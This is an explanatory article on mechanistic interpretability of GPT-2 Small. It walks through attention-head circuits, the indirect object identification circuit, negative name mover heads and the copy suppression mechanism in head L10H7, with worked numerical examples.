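# Copy suppression, successor heads and the search for general mechanisms in language models

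## What are attention heads, circuits and general mechanisms?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out by studying its weights and internal activity. Much of this work concerns language models, which continue a text by predicting its next word. A whole model is too large to understand at once, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and look for the parts responsible. Occasionally, a part found this way turns out to do the same job in unrelated text. The two best-known cases are copy suppression, in which one part of a model lowers the score of a word that other parts predict will be repeated from earlier in the text, and successor heads, which turn an item in an ordered series into the next one (Monday into Tuesday). Researchers have not settled whether such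 finds are lucky exceptions or the normal way to discover a model's building blocks.

### One prompt, from tokens to scores

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of similar layers. Researchers in this area usually study GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It first splits a text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments. The prompt "All's fair in love and" becomes six tokens: "All", "'s", "fair", "in", "love", "and". An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

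From then on, each of the six positions has its own running total, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). The heads carry information from one position to another, and the feed-forward layer works on each position separately.

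After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector at the final position into 50,257 scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. The right continuation is "war", but a model can lean towards "love" merely because that word has just occurred. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses this phrase to illustrate that tendency.

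Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(\text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{feed-forward outputs}\Big).$$

A researcher can therefore calculate how many points a particular head added to "love". The model rescales the vector just before the unembedding (a step called layer normalisation), so the sum is exact only if the researcher holds that scale fixed.

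### The two halves of a head

A head's output depends on two separate computations: how much weight to give each earlier token, and what to add once a token has received weight. Call the position that receives the information $i$ and the position it comes from $j$, with residual stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") gives a score to each pair,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

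where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's internal size, 64 in GPT-2 Small. Softmax over all $j$ up to and including $i$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to one. To say that a head "attends to" a token means only that this weight is large. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") then fixes what the head adds to the stream at $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

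Both matrices act on internal vectors that can't be read directly, so Elhage and colleagues used matrix products to convert them into tables indexed by tokens. For a head in the first layer of an attention-only model, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ contains a score for every pair of tokens. In $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, the column for "love" shows how much attending to "love" adds to each token's logit. The diagonal of this second table gives each token's effect on its own logit. Large positive values there mean that the head copies the tokens it attends to, and large negative values mean that it suppresses them.

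Here is a small example in which all the numbers are invented. A head at the position of "and" has these scores:

| Source token | Score from the QK circuit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.016 |
| 's | 0 | 0.016 |
| fair | 1 | 0.043 |
| in | 0 | 0.016 |
| love | 4 | 0.866 |
| and | 1 | 0.043 |

Suppose that full attention to "love" would add 3 points to the logit of "love" and nothing to that of "war", and that the small contributions of the other five tokens can be ignored. The head then adds 0.866 × 3, or about 2.6 points, to "love". If the logits were 10 for "love" and 11 for "war" beforehand, "love" now leads by 12.6 to 11, and its probability, counting only these two candidates, rises from 27% to 83%. If full attention subtracted 3 points instead, the same attention would lower the logit of "love" to 7.4 and its probability to below 3%.

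The two halves are separable. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. The separation also limits what a head can do, as they found in one-layer models. A single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit has no access to the "in" or "at".

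Each of these tables has roughly 2.5 billion entries, so reading them is still laborious. For a head in a later layer, $x_i$ and $x_j$ also contain whatever earlier heads have added, so the plain embedding no longer describes the input.

### Induction heads

Heads that build on earlier heads can do more than look up pairs of words. The standard example is the induction head. When the current token has appeared before, this head raises the score of the token that followed it last time. If a story has already mentioned "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "urs" an induction head raises the score of "ley".

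This takes two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each position some information about the token just before it, so the vector at "ley" includes information about "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head's QK circuit matches it against that information, and the head attends to "ley", the token after the earlier "urs". The head's OV circuit then copies "ley". Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a string of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, which rules out a reliance on ordinary word statistics.

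### How researchers measure what a part does

Tables of weights show what a head would do with a given input. Researchers use several other techniques to learn what it does in a running model and how much the model depends on it.

Multiplying the residual stream at an intermediate layer by $W_U$, as though it were the final one, gives the model's provisional prediction at that point. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this method, the logit lens, in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. Applied to the 48-layer version of GPT-2 as it processed "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and only in later layers the correct "oregressive". Nostalgebraist warns that the lens brings out only some of the information in the stream. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) got no plausible predictions from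 it on the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, so a lens-based result from GPT-2 may not carry over to another model family.

The direct effect of a head on a token's logit is the quantity in the invented example, the head's output at the final position multiplied by the token's row of $W_U$. It leaves out anything the head does by changing the input of later heads. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so a single score means little, and researchers often report the difference between two tokens' scores. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did so in *Interpretability in the Wild* for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

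Removing a component is a blunter test. One way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment removes. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name occurred twice. Ablation can also trigger self-repair, where later components change their output and partly compensate for the missing one. Ferrando and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to draw conclusions about any single component, because the ablation then understates its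 normal contribution.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which isolates one route between two components. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a sentence and a copy with other names. The researcher records the activity of every head on both prompts, then reruns the original with every head held at its value from that prompt except the sender, whose output comes from the other prompt. This run produces an altered input for the receiver. In a final run, only the receiver gets the altered input, and everything after it proceeds normally. If the model's preference for the right answer weakens considerably, the route matters. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), path patching differs from other kinds of patching in that it exposes how components influence each other. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), by Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod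 and colleagues, extended the method from single routes to arbitrary sets of them.

The last tool is a correction to the QK and OV tables. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and its first feed-forward layer, MLP0, appears to supply much of the information that identifies each token. McDougall and colleagues therefore replace the raw embedding with the effective embedding, the output of MLP0 for a token on its own. Their best evidence is that deleting the raw embedding from the stream just after MLP0 slightly improved the model, lowering the average loss (the penalty for giving the true next token too little probability) over 3,000 documents from 3.047 to 3.044. Other researchers made the same substitution in a different model and got clearer OV results than with the embedding (*Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, 2024). The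 effective embedding is still an approximation. For the head that McDougall and colleagues studied, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero; some papers write 10.7), using it in place of the true input on the key side lowered attention to the important tokens by a median of 0.09, when average attention to them was only 0.21.

### From a circuit to a general mechanism

Researchers can use these tools to look for a circuit. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the connections between them. They call any subgraph responsible for some behaviour a circuit, and test it by ablating everything outside the subgraph to see whether the behaviour remains. A circuit in this sense is always specific to a behaviour and a set of prompts. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa,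 Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue for studying weights, which requires no prompts, because findings from particular sentences depend on those sentences.

A general mechanism is a component, or a small group of components, that performs the same operation well beyond the setting where it was first noticed. But researchers use "general" to make several different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

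Some researchers call a component general if it serves many tasks. They show this by finding the circuits for two or more different tasks and comparing them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) does this for indirect object identification (IOI) and a puzzle about the colours of objects. This evidence is limited because researchers choose the tasks, and a head that appears in the circuits for five templates may mostly do something else.

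McDougall and colleagues make a stronger claim, that one description covers most of what a head does in ordinary text. They run the model on OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and measure how much of the head's total effect remains when they delete everything the description leaves out. Using ordinary text prevents them from picking favourable prompts, and anything else the head does counts against the description.

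To test whether a mechanism generalises across models, researchers have to look for heads with the same function, because a head's number, such as L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, doesn't identify a matching head in another model. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also form many induction heads, and that these depend on a previous-token head, as in toy models. A mechanism found in different models may still explain only a small part of any one head's behaviour.

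Induction heads do well on all of these counts, but their operation can serve different purposes in different circuits. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output signaled to later heads that a name had occurred twice, instead of continuing a repeated phrase.

The value of studying circuits depends heavily on how common such parts are. Finding a circuit takes a lot of work, because someone has to design the prompts and their counterparts and then sort through the candidate components by hand. Merullo and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a model handles each task in its own way. Since the list of tasks has no end, a circuit for each one would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. But GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and if many of them each do one describable thing wherever they are active, the work on one sentence type can be reused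 for the next. A catalogue of parts could then eventually help explain how the model handles text that nobody has tested.

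## How did a study of one sentence type find heads that lower the right answer?

Wang and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wanted to explain from start to finish how GPT-2 Small completes one kind of sentence. They picked indirect object identification because it is a real piece of English grammar and because a simple procedure gives the answer. They were looking for the parts that help the model find the right name, and they found those along with two heads that consistently lower that name's score.

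### The task

Each prompt introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the giver or speaker, and stops just before the other person's name. The prompts came from 15 templates, including one in which the two people have a long argument and then one says something to the other. A program filled in the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every filler was a single token, so that words lined up across prompts. Each template also had a version with the first two names swapped, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the name in a fixed position.

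Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the other one, and ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that the logit difference equals the log odds between the two names. A difference of 3.5 therefore makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

The 99.3% figure compares only the two names and ignores the other 50,255 tokens. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, shows a typical case. For the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. The runner-up is "the" at 15.38, just ahead of "John" at 15.35. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports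 roughly 80% accuracy on the task, which fits a stricter count where the right name must rank above every other token.

### The circuit on one sentence

A model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by listing the names, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes that together do roughly this.

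The work starts at the second "John", where three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and add information about its position. Four induction heads provide the same information less directly. Two previous-token heads have already recorded at "went" that the previous word is "John". The induction heads at the second "John" therefore attend to "went", and their output signals to later heads that "John" is repeated.

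Next, at the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (the S is for "subject") attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and move information from it to the final position. This changes the query side of later heads, the half of the attention score that depends on the receiving position, so that those heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy her name into the prediction. Eight more heads, the backup name movers, take over this copying only when researchers remove the regular name movers. The last two of the 26 heads were unexpected.

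What the S-inhibition heads pass on turned out to have two parts: which name occurred twice, and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by building prompts in which one part was correct and the other reversed, and transplanting the S-inhibition heads' output from those prompts into normal runs. The logit difference, normally 3.55, fell to 1.77 when only the identity was reversed. It fell to −0.99 when only the position was reversed, so the model now preferred "John". The results fit a simple sum,

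$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 for correct position information and −1 for reversed, and $t$ does the same for identity, with 0 for an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity, which someone who only read the three-step procedure would not have guessed.

The account also predicts that repeating "Mary" should make the model prefer the wrong name more often, because the circuit works by detecting repeats. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, given enough effort,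 so I count this as modest support for the detailed account and good support for the role of repetition.

### Two heads with the wrong sign

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, starting with the heads that affect the logits directly. To find them, they tested each head separately, using path patching to replace its output on the route to the logits with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave". If the head helps the model choose "Mary" over "John", the logit difference should fall.

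Intervening on L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Intervening on L10H7 or L11H10 sharply increased it, so these two heads normally lower "Mary" relative to "John", on a task where the model nearly always ranks the two names correctly.

To test what the heads do with the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues computed a copy score. They took the vector at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, as though the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name is among the five highest-scoring tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. For L10H7 and L11H10, they first flipped the sign of the OV matrix, so the score in effect measured how often the name was among the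 five tokens the head lowers most. The score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. These two heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name mover heads, attend to the same place as the name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Figures in their appendix show why these heads would have been easy to miss by removing heads one at a time. The 26-head circuit, run with everything else mean-ablated, has a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing L11H10 gives 3.13 and removing L10H7 gives 3.27, so neither looks important, but removing both gives 4.07. Apparently each head does more of the suppressing when the other is gone. Path patching to the logits avoids this because it holds the other heads at their usual values while it changes one.

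### Why a known right answer makes such heads visible

The task has one right name and one wrong name that are otherwise alike, so a head's contribution to the logit difference between them is positive if it favors the right name and negative if it favors the wrong one. Much of the model's computation on these prompts goes into predicting that some name comes next, but a component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference between two of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives this as the reason that the logit difference isolates the IOI circuit well.

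The choice of measure can change which heads a search detects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the search with a simpler method, which runs an altered prompt but replaces one head's output with its output on the original prompt. They altered the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. They detected both negative heads when they measured logit difference, but missed L11H10 when they measured the probability of the original right answer.

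Probability can miss negative heads because it cannot go below zero. On the altered prompt, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no head can lower that average by more than 0.03. The detection threshold was a drop of 0.027, and L11H10 caused a drop of 0.022, so it was missed. When the altered prompt uses three unrelated names, the starting probability is about 0.0005, and the probability measure misses both heads while the logit difference still detects them. Zhang and Nanda recommend against using probability for this reason.

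The task also helped in a way that had more to do with luck. In every IOI prompt, the right answer is a word that has already occurred, so any head that tends to lower the scores of earlier words does harm on every prompt, and the average harm is large. In ordinary text, a repeated word is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the same head would help in some places and hurt in others.

### How far to trust the circuit

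Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria and reported that it fails the most challenging tests. The first criterion, faithfulness, compares the circuit on its own with the whole model. The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it.

A circuit can pass that test and still leave out backup components that the model uses when others fail. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checks that the two still behave alike. The gap between them was small when the removed heads were a random selection or a whole class, such as the name movers. But a greedy search for the most damaging selections found some where the gap was as large as 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what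 the sets had in common. Evidently, components outside the 26 heads can perform much of the task, and the paper does not identify them.

A head passes the minimality test if removing it changes the result once some suitable set of other heads is also removed. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, and some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The study also left the feed-forward layers intact. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

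A circuit can get a good faithfulness score without including negative heads. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit with no negative or backup heads, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their main circuit. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference probably offset the loss of heads that raise it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the underlying problem that a circuit's logit difference can be above or below the model's. A researcher who wanted only a small circuit with a logit difference close to the model's would have had no reason to include the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10.

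None of this casts much doubt on the two negative heads themselves, whose effect appears in the direct measurement and in the weights. Researchers still rely on these results. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the published circuit and L10H7 to test a new claim about ablation, partly because others had already established the heads' roles.

### The hedging guess, and what the name took for granted

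Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces negative heads because they help the model hedge. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true next token, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model raises the probability of its favourite word from 90% to 99%, and the only other candidate falls from 10% to 1%. The loss drops by about 0.1 if the favourite is right, but rises by 2.3 if the other word is right. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the favourite is right more than about 96% of the time, so a head that reduces confidence could be useful.

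Hedging could not help on IOI prompts, however, because the name these heads lower there is always the correct next token. If hedging explains the heads, the benefit has to come from other text, and the study had looked at very little of it. Path patching had used only IOI sentences, and the copy score had used only names. The study called the heads "negative name movers" after their role in this one task, which assumed that they deal in names.

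In the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and then repeated in the same order, so that in the second half the next token is predictable from the first. The negative heads lowered the right token's score there too, although the text had no grammar and no indirect object. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the heads are involved beyond the IOI task, but did not pursue it. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda shares a list of open problems from Alexandre Variengien, one of the study's co-authors, including what the negative heads do outside IOI and whether they ever help the prediction.

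McDougall and colleagues later answered both questions by describing L10H7 as a head that lowers the score of any earlier word the model is about to repeat. They did not settle whether it hedges. In their measurements, removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident overall, as the hedging guess would predict. But they point out that the head may have formed to correct earlier parts of the model that copy words too readily, in which case the better calibration is a side effect.

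## What is copy suppression, and how much of one head does it explain?

McDougall and colleagues call the procedure they found in L10H7 copy suppression. They estimate that it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions in ordinary text. To their knowledge, nobody had described any component of a language model as completely before. The 76.9% figure depends a good deal on how they define the head's effect and what they compare it with.

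### The three steps on one phrase

Copy suppression begins when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. In "All's fair in love and", some of these layers copy "love" forward, so the residual stream at "and" favours "love" as the next word. This prediction causes L10H7 to attend from "and" back to "love", and the head's OV circuit then adds a vector at "and" that lowers the logit of "love".

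In the invented example from earlier, a copying head left "love" ahead of "war" by 12.6 to 11. Suppose L10H7 then gives "love" an attention weight of 0.75, and full attention would take 4 points off its score (these numbers are also invented). The head takes off 3 points, which leaves "love" at 9.6. "War" now leads with a probability of 80%, counting only these two words.

Suppose instead that the earlier layers had copied nothing and "love" had a score of only 5. The word is in the same place in the text, but the stream no longer predicts it, so the head gives it an attention weight of perhaps 0.05 and lowers its score by 0.2 points. The reduction in copy suppression therefore depends on the prediction, whereas a head that always attended to the latest noun and lowered its score would take off the same amount in both cases.

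The head suppresses a copied prediction whether or not it is correct. On an IOI sentence, the name movers correctly predict "Mary", and the head lowers that name's logit, though not by enough to change the model's choice. This explains why the head contributes negatively on that task.

### Words that are not names

The label that Wang and colleagues chose, "negative name mover", suggests a different account, in which the head deals specifically with names. On a names-only account, L10H7 should do little where the next word is an ordinary noun. McDougall and colleagues found cases like these in OpenWebText:

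| Text so far | Wrong word that L10H7 suppresses | Actual next word |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess … | Adobe | passwords |
| … tourist area in Beijing. A university in … | Beijing | Northeastern |
| … successfully stopped cocaine and … | cocaine | alcohol |

Copy suppression covers "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine", because in each case the model was about to repeat a word from earlier in the text. The account based on people's names could be stretched to all proper nouns, which would include "Adobe" and "Beijing" but not "cocaine". Even "Adobe" fits that account poorly, because "easy-to-guess" would normally be followed by a thing rather than a name.

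Other researchers proposed that heads like L10H7 help the model give true answers. They studied prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", and multiplied the attention that certain heads pay to the false answer. The model then gave the true answer more often, so they called these "factual recall heads". Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated this work in *Tracing Facts or just Copies* on GPT-2, where the main heads of this kind are L10H7 and L11H10, and on a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. They reasoned that heads that target falsehoods should leave a true answer alone, whereas copy suppression would lower a true answer too whenever the prompt contains it. They found that strengthening the heads can also inhibit correct facts, as copy suppression predicts. The size of the effect also varies with the subject area,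 especially in the larger model, which the three steps alone do not predict.

### The text where the head matters most

Because hand-picked examples can make a weak explanation look good, McDougall and colleagues also took a sample. They ran the model on OpenWebText, mean-ablated L10H7's effect on the output, and measured how much the loss rose on each next-token prediction. They then sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which together account for half of its total benefit.

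A sampled case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Just before L10H7, one of the model's ten most confident predictions, according to the logit lens, was a token that already appeared in the text.
- That token was one of the two to which L10H7 attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three criteria, but the selection favours this result. A head that makes repeated words less likely will help most where the model was about to repeat a word wrongly, and the sample was drawn from the cases where the head helped most. The sample excludes the remaining 95% of predictions, which account for the other half of the benefit, and all cases where the head made the prediction worse.

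McDougall and colleagues also compared the head's direct and indirect effects on the loss. Ablating the direct route to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, while ablating all the indirect routes, through later components, raised it by only 0.0016. They therefore limited their explanation to the direct route, and their later scores do not cover the indirect routes.

### What the head adds to the stream

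The next tests use no text at all, only the model's weights. The OV table for L10H7, with the effective embedding in place of the raw one, is

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Each column lists how much attending to one token adds to every logit. If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, each token's own entry should be among the lowest in its column.

For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's own entry is among the ten lowest of the 50,257 in its column. A randomly chosen entry would be that low about one time in 5,000. For 98.86%, the token's own entry is in the lowest 5%. This rules out the names-only account more thoroughly than any set of examples could, because most of the vocabulary is unrelated to names.

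The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the", "to" and "their". McDougall and colleagues suggest that this is because most content words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so earlier layers can improve predictions by copying them, and sometimes copy too much. An earlier "of" gives almost no information about whether "of" will come next, so there is little copying to correct. But GPT-2 Small also has shorter unembedding vectors for function words, which fits other explanations. The paper's appendix on function words puts the share of suppressed tokens at 92.59%, with 3,724 exceptions. This does not match the figure of 84.70%, which would leave about 7,700. The paper does not say whether it used a looser threshold in the appendix.

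The finding from the weights might not hold in real sentences, where the vector at each position contains far more than the identity of one token. McDougall and colleagues therefore collected the cases in OpenWebText where L10H7 gave an earlier token an attention weight above 10%. In 78.24% of them, that token was among the ten that the head lowered most, which is close to the figure from the weights.

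In 42% of cases, the head lowered another token the most, but the attended token was still among the ten it lowered most. In 90% of those cases, the other token was a variant of the same word. After "America's private prisons", for example, the head attends to "prisons" but lowers "prison" most. Other pairs differ in a capital letter, a preceding space, a verb ending or the way the model splits the word into tokens. Variants of a word have similar vectors, so lowering one tends to lower the others. McDougall and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the pattern, because the average cosine similarity between the two tokens' vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.520. They speculate that the head suppresses a word together with related words.

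### What the head attends to

To test the attention step, McDougall and colleagues needed a query that stands for a prediction. They used the unembedding vector of a token, which is roughly what the stream would contain if the model predicted that token and nothing else. For the keys they used the effective embedding again. The resulting table is

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

The row for "love" lists the attention score that each possible earlier token would get while the model predicts "love". Copy suppression requires "love" to score highest in its own row. Of the tokens in the vocabulary, 95.72% scored highest in their own rows.

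There is a simpler explanation for such a result. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is known as tied embeddings, so the vector for "the current word is love" closely resembles the vector for "the next word is love". In a model with tied embeddings and no layers in between, the table of scores for the next word would be $W_E^{\top} W_E$. This table is symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Its diagonal entries would also be large, because each is the product of a vector with itself, so the model would tend to predict that every word immediately repeats.

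Because the embeddings are tied, L10H7 might only be matching similar vectors. A duplicate token head, which attends to earlier copies of the *current* word, might also score well in a test that uses predictions as queries. McDougall and colleagues ran a control that used the effective embedding for both queries and keys, so that each query represented the current word. If L10H7 only matched similar vectors, each token's query should still score highest with that token's own key.

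When L10H7's queries were predictions, the median token ranked first in its row. When they were the current word, the median rank fell to between 64th and 79th. The duplicate token head L3H0 showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for the current word and about 1,900 for a prediction. For the name movers, the best median rank under any combination was 561. So L10H7's attention depends mainly on the predicted word. A rank of 70 out of 50,257 is still far better than chance, which suggests that the head also does some matching of the current word.

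One theory is that negative heads might form during training to cancel the tendency of models with tied embeddings to repeat the current word. McDougall and colleagues point out that negative heads also appear in models without tied embeddings, so this can't be the general reason, although the strongest ones they found were all in models with tied embeddings.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

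The tests on the weights show that L10H7 can carry out copy suppression, but not how much else it does. To find out, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression.

The head's output at a position $D$ is a sum over the earlier tokens $S$, each of which contributes

$$r_S = A_{DS}\, W_{OV}\, x_S.$$

The ablation changes this sum in two ways. On the OV side, it keeps only the part of $r_S$ that lies along the unembedding vector $u_S$ of the attended token, and only if that part is negative:

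$$r_S \;\rightarrow\; \min\!\left(0,\; \frac{r_S \cdot u_S}{\lVert u_S \rVert^2}\right) u_S.$$

On the QK side, the ablation keeps the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the destination position $D$, according to the logit lens, and replaces the others with their averages. In "All's fair in love and", it keeps the contribution from "love", but only as a reduction along the direction of "love".

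The OV rule keeps any decrease in the attended word's own logit, so most of what it deletes is the head's effect on other words, including part of its effect on variants, such as "prison" when the head attends to "prisons".

To score the ablation, McDougall and colleagues needed a measure of how far it moves the model's predictions. They used the KL divergence, which compares the model's normal probabilities $\pi$ with the probabilities $\pi'$ after an intervention:

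$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they move apart. They averaged it over OpenWebText for two interventions. One mean-ablates the head's whole direct effect, which gives $D_{MA}$, the damage from losing the head. The other is the ablation that keeps only copy suppression, which gives $D_{CSPA}$, the damage that remains when the model still has that part. The ratio $D_{CSPA}/D_{MA}$ is the share of the damage that copy suppression fails to prevent, so the share it does prevent is

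$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{CSPA}}{D_{MA}}.$$

The score is 1 if copy suppression reproduces the head's full effect on the output, and 0 if keeping only copy suppression is no better than removing the head.

| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only what the head adds (OV) | 81.1% |
| Only which tokens it adds it from (QK) | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Restricting the OV circuit alone loses 18.9 points, restricting the QK circuit alone loses 4.8, and restricting both loses 23.1, so the losses are nearly additive. Most of the loss comes from the OV circuit, where the head does more than lower the logit of the exact word it attends to.

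McDougall and colleagues also sorted all the predictions into 100 equal groups by how much removing the head changed the output. Copy suppression explained 88.1% of the head's effect in the group where the output changed most, so the description is most accurate where the head has the largest effect. These figures come from the 2023 preprint, and the version in the proceedings of the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024 repeats them all. It also changes the subtitle from *Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head* to *Comprehensively Understanding a Motif in Language Model Attention Heads* and adds evidence from other models.

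### How to read 76.9%

The score is the share of L10H7's direct effect on next-token probabilities that copy suppression reproduces, averaged over web text. It doesn't show that the head does copy suppression about three quarters of the time, or that three quarters of what the head adds is copy suppression.

Another invented example shows why. Suppose L10H7 shifts the gap between "love" and "war" by 3 points, half by lowering "love" and half by raising "war" in a way unrelated to copy suppression. For simplicity, assume that the head's average effect on both words is zero. The ablation then keeps the 1.5 points from lowering "love" and deletes the 1.5 points from raising "war".

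| | Logit of "love" | Logit of "war" | Probability of "love" | KL divergence from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 11.1 | 12.5 | 20% | 0 |
| Head's direct effect removed | 12.6 | 11.0 | 83% | 0.970 |
| Only copy suppression kept | 11.1 | 11.0 | 52% | 0.227 |

The effect explained is 1 − 0.227/0.970, or 77%, although the ablation missed half of what the head did to the logits. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so missing half of the change causes only about a quarter of the KL divergence that ablating the whole head would. By the same arithmetic, we would expect a score of 76.9% if copy suppression missed a little under half of the head's effect on the logits everywhere. The real errors are uneven, so this is only a rough estimate.

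McDougall and colleagues also calculated the score from changes in the loss, which depends on the word that actually came next. Copy suppression explained 82% of the average change in loss, but errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average. When they used the absolute change on each prediction instead, the share fell to 45%, so the ablation's typical error was more than half as large as the head's typical effect. They attribute part of the gap to cases where the right word has a tiny probability. A change in that word's logit hardly affects the KL divergence, but it does affect the loss, and the ablation discards such cases because it keeps only strongly predicted words. For the 1% of predictions where the head changed the loss most, the score based on absolute changes was 73.3%.

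The loss measurements also showed that L10H7 made predictions worse almost as often as it improved them, though it helps on average. Most heads in the last three layers also worsen more than a quarter of predictions.

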